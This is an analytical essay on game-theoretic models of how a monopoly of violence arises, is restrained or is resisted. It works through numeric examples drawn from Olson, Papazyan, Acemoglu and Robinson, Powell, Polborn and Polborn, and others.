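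The difference form gives a more hopeful result because unarmed people still have some chance of keeping their property. With k = 0.04 and the original 30% destruction, the best surprise attack costs about 20 and leaves the attacker with 38.6 on average. Two unarmed sides can then live in peace if the poorer one has at least 38.6% of the wealth. Unarmed peace therefore depends heavily on whether a small armed group can overcome an unarmed population.

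Expectations matter even when these conditions hold. A side that expects its neighbour to attack will arm, and once armed, it may do best to strike first. Two neighbours can therefore end up at war even though both would have preferred unarmed peace. They may need to talk beforehand to be sure that both are planning on peace. If each can also inspect the other's preparations and respond in time, neither can win everything with a token force.

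### Tribute as the price of restraint

If a ruler owns too little wealth to be satisfied with peace, others can pay him tribute to keep it. Tribute restrains him just as owning more wealth would. For example, when wealth is divided 75/25 and a = 2.9, no peaceful monopoly exists, but a payment of 5 to the ruler changes the division to 80/20, where one does.

The payment has to be much larger if wealth starts out equal. With 50 on each side, the subjects would have to hand over 30 to reach an 80/20 split. The ruler would spend 10 on arms and consume 70. The subjects would consume 20, although they could have had more than 40 in an armed peace. They would accept this only if they had already lost their chance to arm, for instance because the ruler had armed first and could attack before they caught up.

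Timing also affects how strong the ruler needs to be. Subjects who own only 20 can spend at most 20 on a revolt, but subjects who own 50 and are about to pay 30 in tribute can revolt before they pay. In the example, their best revolt costs about 31. To deter it, the ruler needs arms that are 3.3 times as effective instead of 2.9. Collecting tribute every year takes a little more force than ruling people who are already poor, so a ruler who collects tribute has some reason to seize land and other lasting sources of income instead.

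Bargaining over tribute becomes harder when nobody is sure who is stronger. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models a government proposing a transfer to another group when their relative military strength is uncertain, to find when some transfer would guarantee peace. Uncertainty can cause a revolt in the 80/20 example. If the ruler's arms are known to be three times as effective, a revolt would bring the subjects 19.6 on average, so they stay at peace. If the ratio is equally likely to be 2 or 4, it is still 3 on average, but a revolt would now bring them 20.4, so they fight. This is because a ratio of 2 raises the subjects' chances by more than a ratio of 4 lowers them.

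The ruler may know that the true figure is 4, in which case a revolt would bring in only 16.3. But potential rebels have no reason to believe him if he says so, because a ruler whose figure was 2 would make the same claim. He can demonstrate his weapons, which may reveal how to defeat them, or ask for less tribute. Either way, he gives up something he could keep if strength were easy to see.

### Why would an armed ruler protect anyone?

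The economist Mancur Olson gave a well-known answer by comparing roving and stationary bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit settles in one place, keeps other bandits out and will rob the same people again next year. He does better if they have seed, tools and a reason to work, so he takes only part of what they produce, as a regular tax.

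Suppose subjects would produce 100 units a year if untaxed, and one unit less for every percentage point of tax. At a tax of 80%, they produce 20 units and the ruler collects 16. At 50%, they produce 50 and he collects 25. A selfish ruler therefore chooses 50%, which leaves his subjects with 25 units instead of 4. He also has reason to fight off robbers, since they take goods he could have taxed.

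But his interest in his subjects' welfare is limited. A ruler who takes half of output gains only half of any increase in it. Suppose a wall has to be rebuilt every year, costs 6 units of butter each time, and saves 10. He would gain only 5 from it, so he won't build it, even though his subjects would gain 4 overall if they could build it jointly. He therefore protects them less than they would protect themselves. He also taxes them as heavily as their willingness to work allows.

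Skaperdas (2011) develops this idea under the name "proprietary public finance", a term he credits to Grossman and Noh. One ruler owns the state and maximises the difference between what he collects and what he spends. The tribute he can demand depends on how well he and the producers can each use force. Total output can be higher than when everyone has to guard their own property, but the ruler takes all of the increase, and producers may be worse off than without him.

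Olson's bandit argument is a weaker defence of monopoly than it might seem. It explains why a ruler may keep raiders out and let people work, but people get the benefits only if they can resist or leave. Skaperdas finds that competition among rulers doesn't solve this problem either, because the rulers spend the gains on fighting each other.

### Are the promises of a sole armed actor credible?

People who disarm in return for a promise of good treatment cannot enforce that promise. If the two equal sides with 3.4 units of arms each both disarmed, they would have nearly seven more units of butter to share. One side could propose that it alone keep a token force, and promise to leave the other with 48 units, which is more than the 46.6 it consumes now. But once the other side has disarmed, the armed side can get 70 by attacking, so it will accept no less and leave the other with at most 30.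 Foreseeing this, the other side should refuse, and both keep buying arms they would rather do without.

The objection doesn't apply when the ruler already has enough wealth to prefer peace. He doesn't need to promise anything, because robbing his subjects would leave him worse off. But the objection does apply to almost any plan for moving from a roughly equal division of force and wealth to a monopoly, and most peaceful routes to a monopoly start from such a division.

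Expected future income can make a promise credible. Suppose subjects produce 100 a year as long as the ruler takes no more than an agreed tribute t. If he ever takes everything, they stop trusting him and from then on produce only 20, which he can seize. There is no destruction and no spending on arms. Let δ be how much the ruler values a unit next year compared with a unit now. Keeping his promise is worth t/(1 − δ), while breaking it brings him 100 at once and 20 in every later year. He keeps it if

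t ≥ 100·(1 − δ) + 20·δ

| Value of next year's unit (δ) | Least tribute that keeps the ruler honest | Left for the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.72 | 42.4 | 57.6 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.99 | 20.8 | 79.2 |

A patient ruler can credibly promise to take much less than he could seize. This fits Olson's stationary bandit and gives a better reason for restraint than the damage from a single war. Patience depends on security as well as character. If a ruler has a discount factor of 0.9 but a one-in-five chance of losing power each year, his effective δ is 0.72, and the least he can credibly promise to take rises from 28 to 42.4. Subjects may therefore be safer under a secure ruler than under one who expects a coup, though a secure ruler is also harder to remove if he turns out to be impatient.

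The condition also depends on how much the subjects can cut production after the ruler breaks his promise. If he could then force them to produce 60 a year instead of 20, he would want 64 every year to keep his promise, even at δ = 0.9. He therefore gains by weakening their power to withhold work.

Subjects also have to be able to recognise betrayal. A ruler who protects people will sometimes use force against thieves and rebels, and his subjects will keep working only if they believe that is why he uses it. If they can't tell punishment from robbery, he can take a little more each year and call the victims criminals. His subjects may then distrust him even when he is honest, which makes honesty less profitable for him.

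Another remedy is to leave some force outside the ruler's control. In the 75/25 example, a tiny army in the subjects' hands was enough to make restraint worth more to the ruler than robbery. Similarly, a ruler who shares power with people able to resist him can credibly promise to respect property, and people will then invest more. But he has to give his partners part of the income. He bears all of that cost while others get much of the benefit from the extra investment, so he is likely to share power with fewer people than would make the country richest.

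Leaving force with others can also mean tolerating its use. *Constitutions and Order* considers societies whose institutions can't influence how income is distributed. An incumbent there may be unable to offer a challenger a reliable share of income, so tolerating some violence by the challenger becomes a credible way to make a settlement worth accepting. The paper uses the constitutional histories of Colombia and the United States to illustrate the difference that influence over distribution makes. Such a settlement gives up the monopoly of violence to keep some order, and it is likely to appeal most where tribute and promises are least reliable.

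All these calculations take the division of wealth as given. A ruler who consumes 70 of every 100 units could invest some of them instead, while his subjects have much less to invest.

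## Do early leads grow until one actor dominates?

An actor that starts ahead can widen its lead by seizing its rivals' wealth or by investing more than they do in future strength. In an invented example of seizure, an actor with wealth of 60 fights two others with 20 each, one after the other. Both sides use everything they have, the winner keeps the loser's wealth, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to its wealth raised to the power m. At m = 2, the leader has a 90% chance of winning the first fight. If it wins, it holds 80 and has a 94% chance in the second, so its overall chance of taking everything is 85%.

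The table shows each actor's chance of ending with everything. If the first rival beats the leader, it goes on to fight the second.

| Decisiveness | Leader (60) | Rival it fights first (20) | Rival it fights second (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 42% | 24% | 33% |
| m = 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| m = 2 | 85% | 9% | 6% |

At m = 1, every fight is a fair bet. An actor with x that fights an actor with y ends up with x + y with probability x/(x + y) and with nothing otherwise, so on average it ends up with x. A series of fair bets is also fair, so a leader that starts with 60 finishes with 60 on average. Since it must finish with either 100 or nothing, it has a 60% chance of finishing with everything. Above m = 1, the richer side gains on average from each fight, and each win makes it richer for the next one. Below m = 1, the poorer side gains on average.

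One actor ends with everything in every row, because the survivors in the example have to keep fighting. A monopoly can therefore arise even where early leads fade, though who will hold it is then harder to predict.

The dividing line is at m = 1 only because both sides commit all their wealth to fighting. In Hirshleifer's model, the poorer side commits a larger share of its wealth than the richer side does, so the line is much higher. Hwang's two estimates of m each come from a single battle. They would give the leader in the example a 50% chance of taking everything under seventeenth-century conditions and a 97% chance under Second World War conditions.

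Better weapons can make up for starting with less wealth. Suppose m = 1 and one of the poorer actors has weapons three times as effective as everyone else's. If it attacks the other poor actor first and the leader second, it has a one-in-two chance of taking everything, although it started with a fifth of the wealth. It has to keep its advantage through both wars, so rivals who can copy its weapons quickly are much safer.

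### Conquest among neighbouring kingdoms

The example fixes in advance who fights whom, whereas *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) lets far-sighted rulers decide for themselves. Each ruler has a kingdom with some resources, and a network determines which kingdoms are neighbours. In each round, a randomly chosen ruler either stays at peace or attacks one or more neighbours in sequence. The winner of a fight takes the loser's whole kingdom, including its borders, and so may gain new neighbours. If the chosen ruler stays at peace, another is picked at random, and the game ends when all the surviving rulers choose peace.

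When m is above 1, the leader does better to attack early. At m = 2, the leader with 60 has an 85% chance of ending with everything if it attacks early, but 69% if it waits for the other two to fight and then takes on the winner. At m = 0.5, waiting raises its chance from 42% to 55%. The best order of attack also depends on m. At m = 2, a ruler with 50 who faces rivals with 30 and 20 wins everything 73% of the time if he attacks the weaker one first and 69% if he attacks the stronger one first. When m is below 1, attacking the stronger one first is slightly better.

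The main result is that if m is above 1 and every kingdom can reach every other by some route, war continues until one ruler is left. The richest ruler expects to gain from each fight, so he attacks, and the others know that he will. In the example at m = 2, a ruler with 20 who waits for the leader's attack has a 9% chance of taking everything if he is the first target and 6% if he is the second. If he attacks the other poor ruler and then the leader, his chance is 15%. Since he started with 20% of the wealth, he still expects to lose by going to war, but he expects to lose more by waiting. Even the poorest rulers therefore attack when they get the chance.

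The richest ruler isn't always the most likely to win. Suppose four neighbours have 40, 28, 22 and 10, and m is so high that the richer side practically always wins. The ruler with 22 can take the kingdom with 10, which makes him richer than the ruler with 28. Beating that ruler then makes him richer than the one with 40. Each of the three richest rulers takes everything if he is randomly picked to attack first. If the poorest is picked first, he attacks the ruler with 22 and loses, which makes that ruler stronger. Overall, the ruler with 22 ends with everything 42% of the time, the richest 33% and the ruler with 28 25%. Dziubiński and colleagues likewise find that, at high m, resources tend to move from the richest and poorest kingdoms to those in the middle.

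This happens because an attacker can finish a whole series of wars before anyone responds. Dziubiński and colleagues also tried a version in which chance picks a new ruler after every war. In their examples at m = 8, the richest ruler then gained much more than before. In all of the many random cases they calculated, with m between 2 and 32, war still continued until one ruler remained. An early lead in wealth therefore helps more when rivals have time to react to each other's attacks than when one quick campaign can decide the outcome.

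Location also matters. If every other kingdom borders only the richest one, none of them can grow by attacking a weaker neighbour first. At high m, the richest kingdom's ruler is then almost certain to win.

When m is below 1, the poorer side gains from a fight on average, but it may gain more by waiting for its rivals to merge. Peace becomes possible because a ruler who starts one war may set off fighting that continues until only one ruler is left, and he expects to lose. In calculations with ten kingdoms, peace was more common when their resources were more similar. If one kingdom is very rich, peace is impossible because the others are willing to fight for its resources.

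Low decisiveness doesn't reliably prevent a monopoly, though. In an earlier version of the model by Dziubiński and colleagues, the loser of a war gives up only part of its territory. In that version, a single ruler emerges whether m is above or below 1, because rulers become harder to eliminate in one defeat as they grow.

The destruction caused by war limits conquest more effectively. Suppose m = 2 and each war destroys 10% of what the two sides own. A ruler with 60 units of wealth can expect to gain by attacking a neighbour with 10, 20 or 40. Attacking a neighbour with 5 would destroy more than the neighbour owns, and a neighbour with 50 is too likely to win.

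A small kingdom can therefore keep two large ones from fighting. Dziubiński and colleagues give an example with m = 16, in which war destroys 20% of the two sides' combined resources. Two kingdoms with resources of 10 and 9 can reach each other only through a small third one. If they shared a border, the larger would attack. But if it first has to conquer a kingdom with 1, it comes out of that war with only 8.8, less than its rival's 9. The small kingdom protects all three as long as it has less than about 1.8, because above that it is worth conquering.

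### Leads that grow through investment

Rulers in the conquest model grow only by taking what others own. In *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, Papazyan (2025) studies rival lineages, which may be families or whole social groups, that build up power over generations. Power is anything that helps them win conflicts over resources, from lobbying to weapons. A lineage that loses a conflict gets none of that period's resources but keeps its power.

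In each period, a lineage inherits a stock of power, loses a fixed amount to decay and decides how much to add. All N lineages then compete for one unit of resources. Lineage i, with power x_i, wins with probability

p_i = exp(k·x_i) / (exp(k·x_1) + … + exp(k·x_N))

This is the difference form of the contest success function for many contenders, with k again measuring how far power decides the outcome. One more unit of power is worth

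k·p_i·(1 − p_i)

to a lineage. This gain is largest, at k/4, for a lineage with an even chance of winning, and close to zero for one that is almost sure to win or lose.

With only two rivals, both gain equally from extra power, so the leader has no stronger reason to invest than the follower. With three or more, the leader always gains more. For example, if k = 4 and three lineages have power of 1, 0 and 0, an extra unit is worth about 0.14 to the leader and 0.07 to each of the others. An early lead can therefore grow even if power costs everyone the same.

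Investment costs are convex, meaning that adding power twice as fast costs more than twice as much. This stops a leader from racing away from close rivals, but it also stops distant followers from catching up in a hurry. As a result, the starting positions largely determine where a society ends up:

- If all the lineages start close together, each keeps investing to avoid falling behind, and all of them reach the maximum power the model allows.
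- If one starts far ahead, the others give up and let their power decay, leaving a dictator.
- If a few start close together and well ahead of the rest, they keep pace with each other while the rest give up, which produces an oligarchy.

Papazyan's main result is that equality among powerful lineages breaks down once there are too many of them. When all N lineages are equally powerful, an extra unit of power is worth k·(N − 1)/N² to each. At k = 4, this is 1 for two lineages, 0.64 for five and 0.28 for thirteen. In one of Papazyan's simulations, the marginal cost of maintaining maximum power is 0.3, so twelve equally powerful lineages would maintain it but thirteen would not.

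Dictatorship survives in large populations. Each powerless lineage keeps a small chance of winning, so the dictator has more reason to invest when there are more of them. In the example with k = 4, an extra unit is worth 0.14 to a dictator with power 1 who faces two powerless lineages, and 0.49 to one who faces nine. Small oligarchies also survive, because each oligarch faces only a few serious rivals. Papazyan concludes that rising concentration of power in today's large countries will not correct itself.

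That conclusion goes further than the model supports. The prize stays at one unit however many lineages compete for it, so each equal contender has less at stake as the population grows. Equality can last if the prize grows too. With the values above, the prize would have to be about 7.6 units for 100 lineages and 75 for 1,000, roughly in proportion to population. Papazyan warns that the required growth could be arbitrarily steep in general, but a proportional increase isn't demanding if the prize is something like public revenue.

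Equality in which nobody has any power is also easier to maintain in a large population. Nobody buys a first unit of power if it costs at least as much as they would gain from it, and that gain, k·(N − 1)/N², shrinks as N rises. In the simulation, a first unit costs 0.75, so this kind of equality is stable with four or more lineages. A large shock could still end it, because a lineage that suddenly acquired a lot of power might keep it.

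The model also assumes that a lineage loses the same amount of power to decay however much it has, so a large army costs no more to maintain than a small one. Papazyan reports that proportional decay gives similar results but is too difficult to analyse fully. The results also require people to be fairly short-sighted. If they care enough about the distant future, the only stable outcome is for everyone to have maximum power, because a temporary sacrifice brings a lasting benefit.

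### Can institutions slow consolidation?

Laws and customs can reduce k, so that the division of resources depends less on power. In an unequal society, this weakens the leader's incentive to gain more power and can slow the rise of a dictator. But it also weakens the incentive that keeps equals investing in power, so it can break up an existing balance of power. With an upkeep cost of 0.3, halving k from 4 to 2 reduces the largest stable group of powerful equals from 12 to 5, while doubling it to 8 raises the number to 25.

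A large enough reduction avoids this problem. If k is below 1.2 in the example, an extra unit of power is never worth its upkeep, so everyone lets their power decay. This case may be the most useful one for designing institutions because it removes the reason to accumulate power, although Papazyan treats it as trivial.

Making power more expensive reduces how much a dictator holds, but makes equality among the powerful harder to sustain. A cap on power limits the strongest actor but does not make an unstable equality stable. Papazyan adds that elites can often get around formal limits, and that any outsider strong enough to impose reform becomes another contender for power.

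### State against society

Papazyan's model extends one from Acemoglu and Robinson's *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (2022), which has only two contenders. In that earlier model, an elite that controls the state competes with the rest of society. The elite builds up the state's capacity to tax, administer and coerce, while society builds up its capacity to organise and act together. Society's capacity covers strikes, protests and political participation, and may include violence.

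When two rivals' chances of winning depend on the difference in their strength, both gain equally from an extra unit of strength, and the gain is largest when they are evenly matched. Acemoglu and Robinson's *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, adds an assumption that lets one rival pull ahead: a side below a threshold of strength needs more resources to add each unit. For instance, a state with no tax offices has to recruit, train and supervise officials before it can raise much revenue.

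An example shows why the starting balance matters. Suppose each side's strength ranges from 0 to 1, and an extra unit of strength is worth 1 minus the gap between the two sides. Each side's marginal cost is 0.3 when it invests nothing, 0.5 when it invests just enough to offset decay, and higher if it invests faster. A side with strength below 0.3 also has an extra cost equal to the shortfall.

| State at the start | Society at the start | Long-run result |
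|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | Inclusive state: both reach 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | Despotic state: state 0.5, society 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | Despotic state: state 0.5, society 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | Weak state: state 0, society 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Inclusive state: both reach 1 |

In the second row, an extra unit is worth 0.6 to both sides. Holding steady takes 0.6 at the margin for society but only 0.5 for the state, so society stands still while the state grows. As the gap widens, further investment becomes less worthwhile for society, and it eventually gives up. The state then has no serious rival and lets its strength fall to 0.5, less than it started with. In the first row, society starts only slightly stronger, but this is enough to get it past the threshold and let it keep up.

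In this model, the states with the most capacity are inclusive ones, which never dominate their societies. A despotic state comes closest to a monopoly of violence, but it has less capacity than an inclusive state because it needs less capacity to stay in control. In a weak state, force remains divided among groups such as clans.

The model also helps explain why war might build states in some places and not in others. Suppose an external threat adds 0.1 to the state's strength. If the state started at 0.2 and society at 0.6, the country would move from the weak path to the inclusive one. But if the state started at 0.6 and society at 0.25, the country would move from the inclusive path to the despotic one.

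Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the three paths with Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro. Switzerland and the core of Prussia had both belonged to the Holy Roman Empire and shared similar feudal roots. Switzerland and Montenegro were both mountainous, with herding economies and a history of feuding clans. But Prussia inherited a militarised state and an especially harsh feudalism, Switzerland had freer peasants and independent cities, and Montenegro's bishop had no power to coerce its clans. These differences fit the model, but historians who already know how each case ended could probably find some early difference to explain almost any outcome.

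### Which assumptions make a lead grow?

The table compares the assumptions that matter most in the three models.

| Assumption | Leads tend to grow if | Leads tend to fade or stop growing if | Can anyone test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness, when all wealth goes into fighting | m is above 1 | m is below 1 | Yes, with records of resources and outcomes |
| Gain from an extra unit of power | The leader gains more | The follower gains more | Partly, from how rivals respond to each other |
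| Cost of adding power | It falls as power grows | It is the same for all or rises | Yes, from budgets |
| Destruction in war | It is low | It is high | Yes, though expected losses matter most |
| Concern for the future | Rivals are short-sighted | Rivals are very patient | Only indirectly |

The result in the second row depends heavily on the contest success function. Under the ratio form with two rivals, a follower with half the leader's arms gains twice as much as the leader from one more unit, so it has more reason to invest if costs are equal. Papazyan's *Power Consolidation in Groups* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, identifies convex costs and the difference form as the two assumptions behind the result. The later version claims that other contest functions would also produce it under mild conditions.

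The little evidence available doesn't favour the difference form, which predicted the winners of Hwang's seventeenth-century battles slightly less well than the ratio form did. Battles are weak evidence against models of political power built up over generations, but nobody seems to have run the same test on long rivalries. Dziubiński and colleagues looked for clear evidence on which contest function fits real wars and found none. They cite the military theorist Clausewitz's claim that an army twice the size of its opponent almost never lost. If that were true of resources in whole wars, m would be about 4 or more, and leads would grow quickly. But any record of victories and defeats, like Hwang's samples, would leave out conflicts in which the weaker side avoided a fight.

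A more direct test would follow rival states over time. If those that fall far behind cut their spending on arms, discouragement is probably the reason, and a lead should last. If they spend more, the gap should narrow. Researchers would have to allow for states that cut spending only because they had become poorer. To test whether large states can grow more cheaply, researchers could compare what an extra soldier or unit of tax revenue costs small and large states.

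Acemoglu and Robinson's account also makes two testable predictions. Among similarly organised societies, states that start with moderate strength should eventually develop more capacity than states that start very weak or dominant. A country should also find it harder to leave despotism the longer it has been despotic. To test either prediction fairly, researchers would need to measure the balance between state and society before they knew the outcome.

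None of the three models includes a leader whose economy grows faster because of its lead, as some people expect with AI. In the models' basic versions, each weaker actor faces the leader alone.

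## Do weaker actors submit, fight or unite?

An actor that expects to be dominated can give up its arms for payment, fight while it still has a chance of winning, or unite with others in the same position. Powell's *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power* (2013) models the choice between payment and war. In each period, a government decides how much to offer an armed opposition and how fast to consolidate its own power. The opposition can accept the offer and let the consolidation go ahead, or fight to disrupt it.

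The outcome depends on what Powell calls "coercive power" and "contingent spoils". Coercive power is, roughly, the government's ability to weaken the opposition by lowering what it can expect from fighting. This differs from coercive capacity, the total force an actor can use. An army that holds the capital but can't reach guerrillas in the mountains may have a lot of capacity but little coercive power over them. Contingent spoils are benefits that begin only after the government has monopolised violence, because people produce and trade more once they feel secure.

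Powell finds that a government with coercive power always tries to monopolise violence. Its method depends on the size of the contingent spoils, which arrive only after the opposition has disarmed. It buys the opposition off if the spoils are small and goes to war if they are large. Larger spoils would leave more to share, but the government can't use them to pay for disarmament before they arrive.

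### Why a declining side may fight now

The difficulty is that a government can hand over this year's income but can't bind itself to share later years' income. Once the opposition is weaker, the government will pay it less, whatever it promised. As Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, explains, if the government makes all the offers, the most the opposition can count on next year is what it could then get by fighting. The smallest payment that keeps the peace this year is therefore

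payment = F(this year) − δ·F(next year)

where F is what the opposition can expect from fighting and δ is again the present value of a unit received next year. If the payment is larger than this year's whole income, the government can't buy peace.

Suppose income is 100 a year and the discount factor δ is 0.9. A war destroys the current year's income and a fifth of all later income, and the winner takes the rest, which is worth 720 today. If the opposition has a 50% chance of winning now, it can expect 360 from fighting. The payment it needs to accept peace depends on how much weaker it will be next year.

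| Opposition's chance of winning next year | Payment needed this year | Can the government pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | Yes |
| 45% | 68 | Yes |
| 40% | 101 | No |
| 30% | 166 | No |
| 10% | 295 | No |

In this example, a fall of ten percentage points in one year is enough to cause a war, even though both sides know each other's strength and war leaves them with less to share. In a bad year with an income of only 60, five points would be enough. Loans or foreign aid can keep the peace by giving the government more to hand over at once.

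*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) reviews several other models with the same problem. Rebels fight while a government is temporarily weak because the government will break its promises once it recovers. A rich elite launches a coup during a slump because it will lose the threat of a coup when the economy improves. A declining state may attack a rising rival before the rival overtakes it.

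Powell also shows that some fighting is unavoidable, however the two sides bargain, if power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus. This surplus is what the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example, peace is worth 1,000 in total and war is worth 720, so the surplus is 280. The opposition's chance of winning would have to fall from 50% to about 1% in a single year to meet this condition.

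War starts much sooner in the table because the government makes every offer and keeps the whole surplus. If the opposition expected to receive the surplus next year, it could safely accept almost any decline. A declining side's decision therefore depends on its future bargaining position as well as its future strength, and an institution that guaranteed it a say could prevent a war. Powell acknowledges that the general condition seems to require a very large shift. He adds that a side losing power can offset part of the loss by spending more on arms, which these models mostly leave out.

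The length of civil wars is some evidence for this explanation. Powell cites the political scientist James Fearon's figures that a quarter of civil wars last at least a decade and a tenth last more than 25 years. Ignorance of the enemy's strength might start a war, but it is hard to see how that ignorance could last so long. The best statistical evidence comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose control make their policies harder to reverse. Powell notes that this is weak evidence about places without strong institutions, and he describes the focus on commitment as a research "bet".

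Weaker actors can also fight to delay their decline. A Berkeley project, summarized by the National Science Foundation (2009), links persistent fighting to this motive. Opposing factions make deals when power is stable or shifting slowly, but rapid shifts lead to fighting, which often stops the government from consolidating power. An opposition with little hope of victory may therefore keep fighting as long as the war keeps the government from growing stronger.

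### Buying off slowly or winning quickly

A government that controls the pace can disarm its opponents in steps small enough that it can afford to compensate them. In the example, the fastest peaceful route takes five years. The government hands all its income to the opposition for four years and about a quarter of it in the fifth, while the opposition's chance of winning falls from 50% to 40%, 29%, 17%, 3% and then zero. These payments are worth 360 today, equal to what the opposition could expect from war. The government keeps 640, compared with an expected 360 from war.

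Paying 36 a year forever would also cost 360, so the government gains nothing by hurrying if there are no contingent spoils. Suppose instead that a fixed amount of extra income appears each year once one side holds all the force. War would destroy a fifth of that income too.

| Contingent spoils per year | Years needed to buy the opposition off | Government's gain from buying off | Government's gain from war |
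|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 640 | 360 |
| 10 | 5 | 663 | 396 |
| 50 | 8 | 675 | 540 |
| 100 | 13 | 534 | 720 |

Larger spoils make war more attractive to the government in two ways. First, the opposition could win them too, so it demands more to disarm, and buying it off takes longer because the government still has only 100 a year to pay with. Second, the government loses more spoils with each year of delay, whereas a victory would bring them in from the next year. In this example, war becomes the government's better choice when the spoils exceed about 75 a year. Powell's model is more complex, but the example gives the same pattern.

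Limited information makes it even harder to buy off opponents. In *A Model of Spoils Politics*, Dal Bó and Powell (2009) consider a government that knows better than the opposition how much there is to share. An opposition that receives a small offer can't tell whether the government is poor or is keeping most of the money.

The peaceful route also assumes that the government can choose how fast its power grows. If its advantage grows whether or not it wants it to, for instance because its economy is expanding faster, it may gain strength faster than it can compensate its opponent. It would then have to limit its own strength, or let someone else guarantee its promises, to avoid giving that opponent a reason to attack early.

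### Three actors who can't trust each other

A third actor can change the balance suddenly by switching sides. Powell points out that two-actor models leave this out, though it may be one of the main causes of rapid shifts. He cites Fearon and David Laitin, who studied 30 civil wars drawn at random from the 139 that had started since 1945 and found that wars were more likely to end when foreign support for one side changed.

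*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three agents who share an income in proportion to their power. Any agent can attack another, and the third can join either side or wait. Two can also agree in advance to attack the third. Allies add their power together, and the ratio form of the contest success function gives each side's chance of winning. The losers drop out, and no agent can commit to not attacking an ally later.

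If war costs nothing, the last two agents will also fight. As in the earlier examples of conquest, the stronger one gains from fighting if m is above 1, and the weaker one gains if m is below 1. Every member of an alliance should therefore expect betrayal, but joining can still be worthwhile. Suppose each of three agents has a third of the power and m = 2. Two allies beat the third agent 80% of the time, and each then has an even chance of beating the other. Each ally therefore has a 40% chance of winning all the income, which is better on average than the third it would get in peace.

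Earlier work by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin had suggested that distrust could keep three rivals at peace. In their model the stronger side always wins, so the weaker ally knows that its partner would eliminate it next and refuses to join an alliance. In Polborn and Polborn's model, luck gives the weaker ally a chance of surviving the betrayal, and if the two allies are nearly equal, that chance is high enough for it to join.

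An agent may also join a war it would have preferred to avoid. Suppose the three agents have power of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, with m = 4. The weakest would refuse an invitation to attack the strongest, since it would win everything only 17% of the time and gets 25% of the income in peace. But if the middle agent attacks the strongest anyway, the weakest can no longer choose peace. Its chance of winning everything is then 16% if it waits and 17% if it joins the middle agent, so it joins. The middle agent then wins everything 66% of the time.

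In other cases, the third agent does better to wait. Polborn and Polborn give an example in which three agents have power of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and m = 2.2. Each battle destroys a fraction of the prize equal to the weaker side's chance of winning, so evenly matched fights destroy the most. The strongest agent attacks the weakest with a 97% chance of winning, and the battle destroys only about 3% of the prize. If the strongest agent wins, it stays at peace with the middle agent, because it can expect 0.54 from peace and only 0.37 from another war.

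The strongest agent can therefore expect 0.525 from the attack as a whole, compared with 0.5 if nobody fights. The middle agent can expect at least 0.442 by staying out but only 0.2 by helping the weakest. The cost of war makes the weakest agent less safe here because it keeps the two stronger agents from fighting each other, so neither has much reason to protect the weakest.

When war costs nothing, the strongest agent may also attack the weakest while the middle one waits, but the winner then fights the middle agent. Polborn and Polborn see this pattern in the breakup of Rome's Second Triumvirate, in which Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus shared power. Octavian moved against Lepidus in 36 BC while Antony stayed out, and later defeated Antony in war.

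A stable division of power is rare because each way of removing one danger tends to create another:

- If m is below 1, the weakest agent gains by attacking the other two.
- If m is above 1 and one agent has more than half the power, it gains by attacking the other two.
- If the three are nearly equal and m is above 1, any two gain by attacking the third.

Some divisions of power between these cases are stable. With power of 0.24, 0.27 and 0.49 and m = 1.2, no agent or pair gains by starting a war. But if m rises to 2, the strongest has a 62% chance of winning everything if it attacks the middle agent while the weakest waits. Polborn and Polborn's paper is an unpublished draft, and direct calculation doesn't confirm every case it lists as stable, so its general finding that stability is rare is more reliable than the exact boundaries it gives. The model also omits risk aversion, which would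 probably make peace more common.

Power is fixed in this model, but the same formula shows why potential allies should act early against a rising leader. At m = 2, two agents who unite against a leader with 40% of the power win 69% of the time, but only 31% if they wait until the leader has 60%. A faster rise leaves them less time to agree and gives them more reason to attack before they are sure they need to. They may attack a leader whose power would have stopped growing on its own.

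### Why force often stays divided

Many governments share their territory with warlords, clans or armed parties, and some make little effort to disarm them, although the discussion so far has assumed that anyone able to monopolise force has reason to try. In some models the profits of ruling keep attracting competitors, while in others the people who could build a monopoly prefer not to.

Konrad and Skaperdas (2006) model protection as a business in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*. Lords compete by fighting over territory rather than by lowering prices, because peasants can't leave for a lord who charges less. Each lord hires warriors to fight other lords and guards to stop bandits. The most likely stable outcome in the model has several lords, each ruling some of the peasants.

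Peasants could avoid paying a lord by defending themselves together, but each has a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose that if everyone gave one unit to the common defence, everyone would get five units' worth of protection. In a village of four, a peasant who gives one unit gets back 1.25 units' worth of protection from it, so he does better to contribute than to guard his own house. In a village of ten he gets back only 0.5, so he guards his own house instead. Self-governing groups therefore have to be small, and a small group next to a powerful lord has to spend so much per person on defence that its members end up poorer than the lord's subjects.

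The model doesn't include the time needed to organise, but it suggests that lords can do so faster than villages. A lord can hire more warriors as soon as he has the money. Villages that want to unite against him have to overcome the same temptation to let others pay, and it gets stronger as their alliance grows. If he expands quickly, they may have to face him one at a time.

Warlords can also survive alongside a ruling coalition. *The economics of violence in natural states* (van Besouw, Ansink and van Bavel, 2016) models people who can raise private armies and must choose between joining an elite and becoming warlords. Members of the elite respect each other's privileges, defend them together and tax production at a rate that leaves people some reason to work. Warlords take everything produced by the people they control. The ratio form gives the share of production each side controls,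 using the number of people on each side instead of arms. The elite's advantage in fighting, θ, corresponds to a in the earlier formula, and m is below 1.

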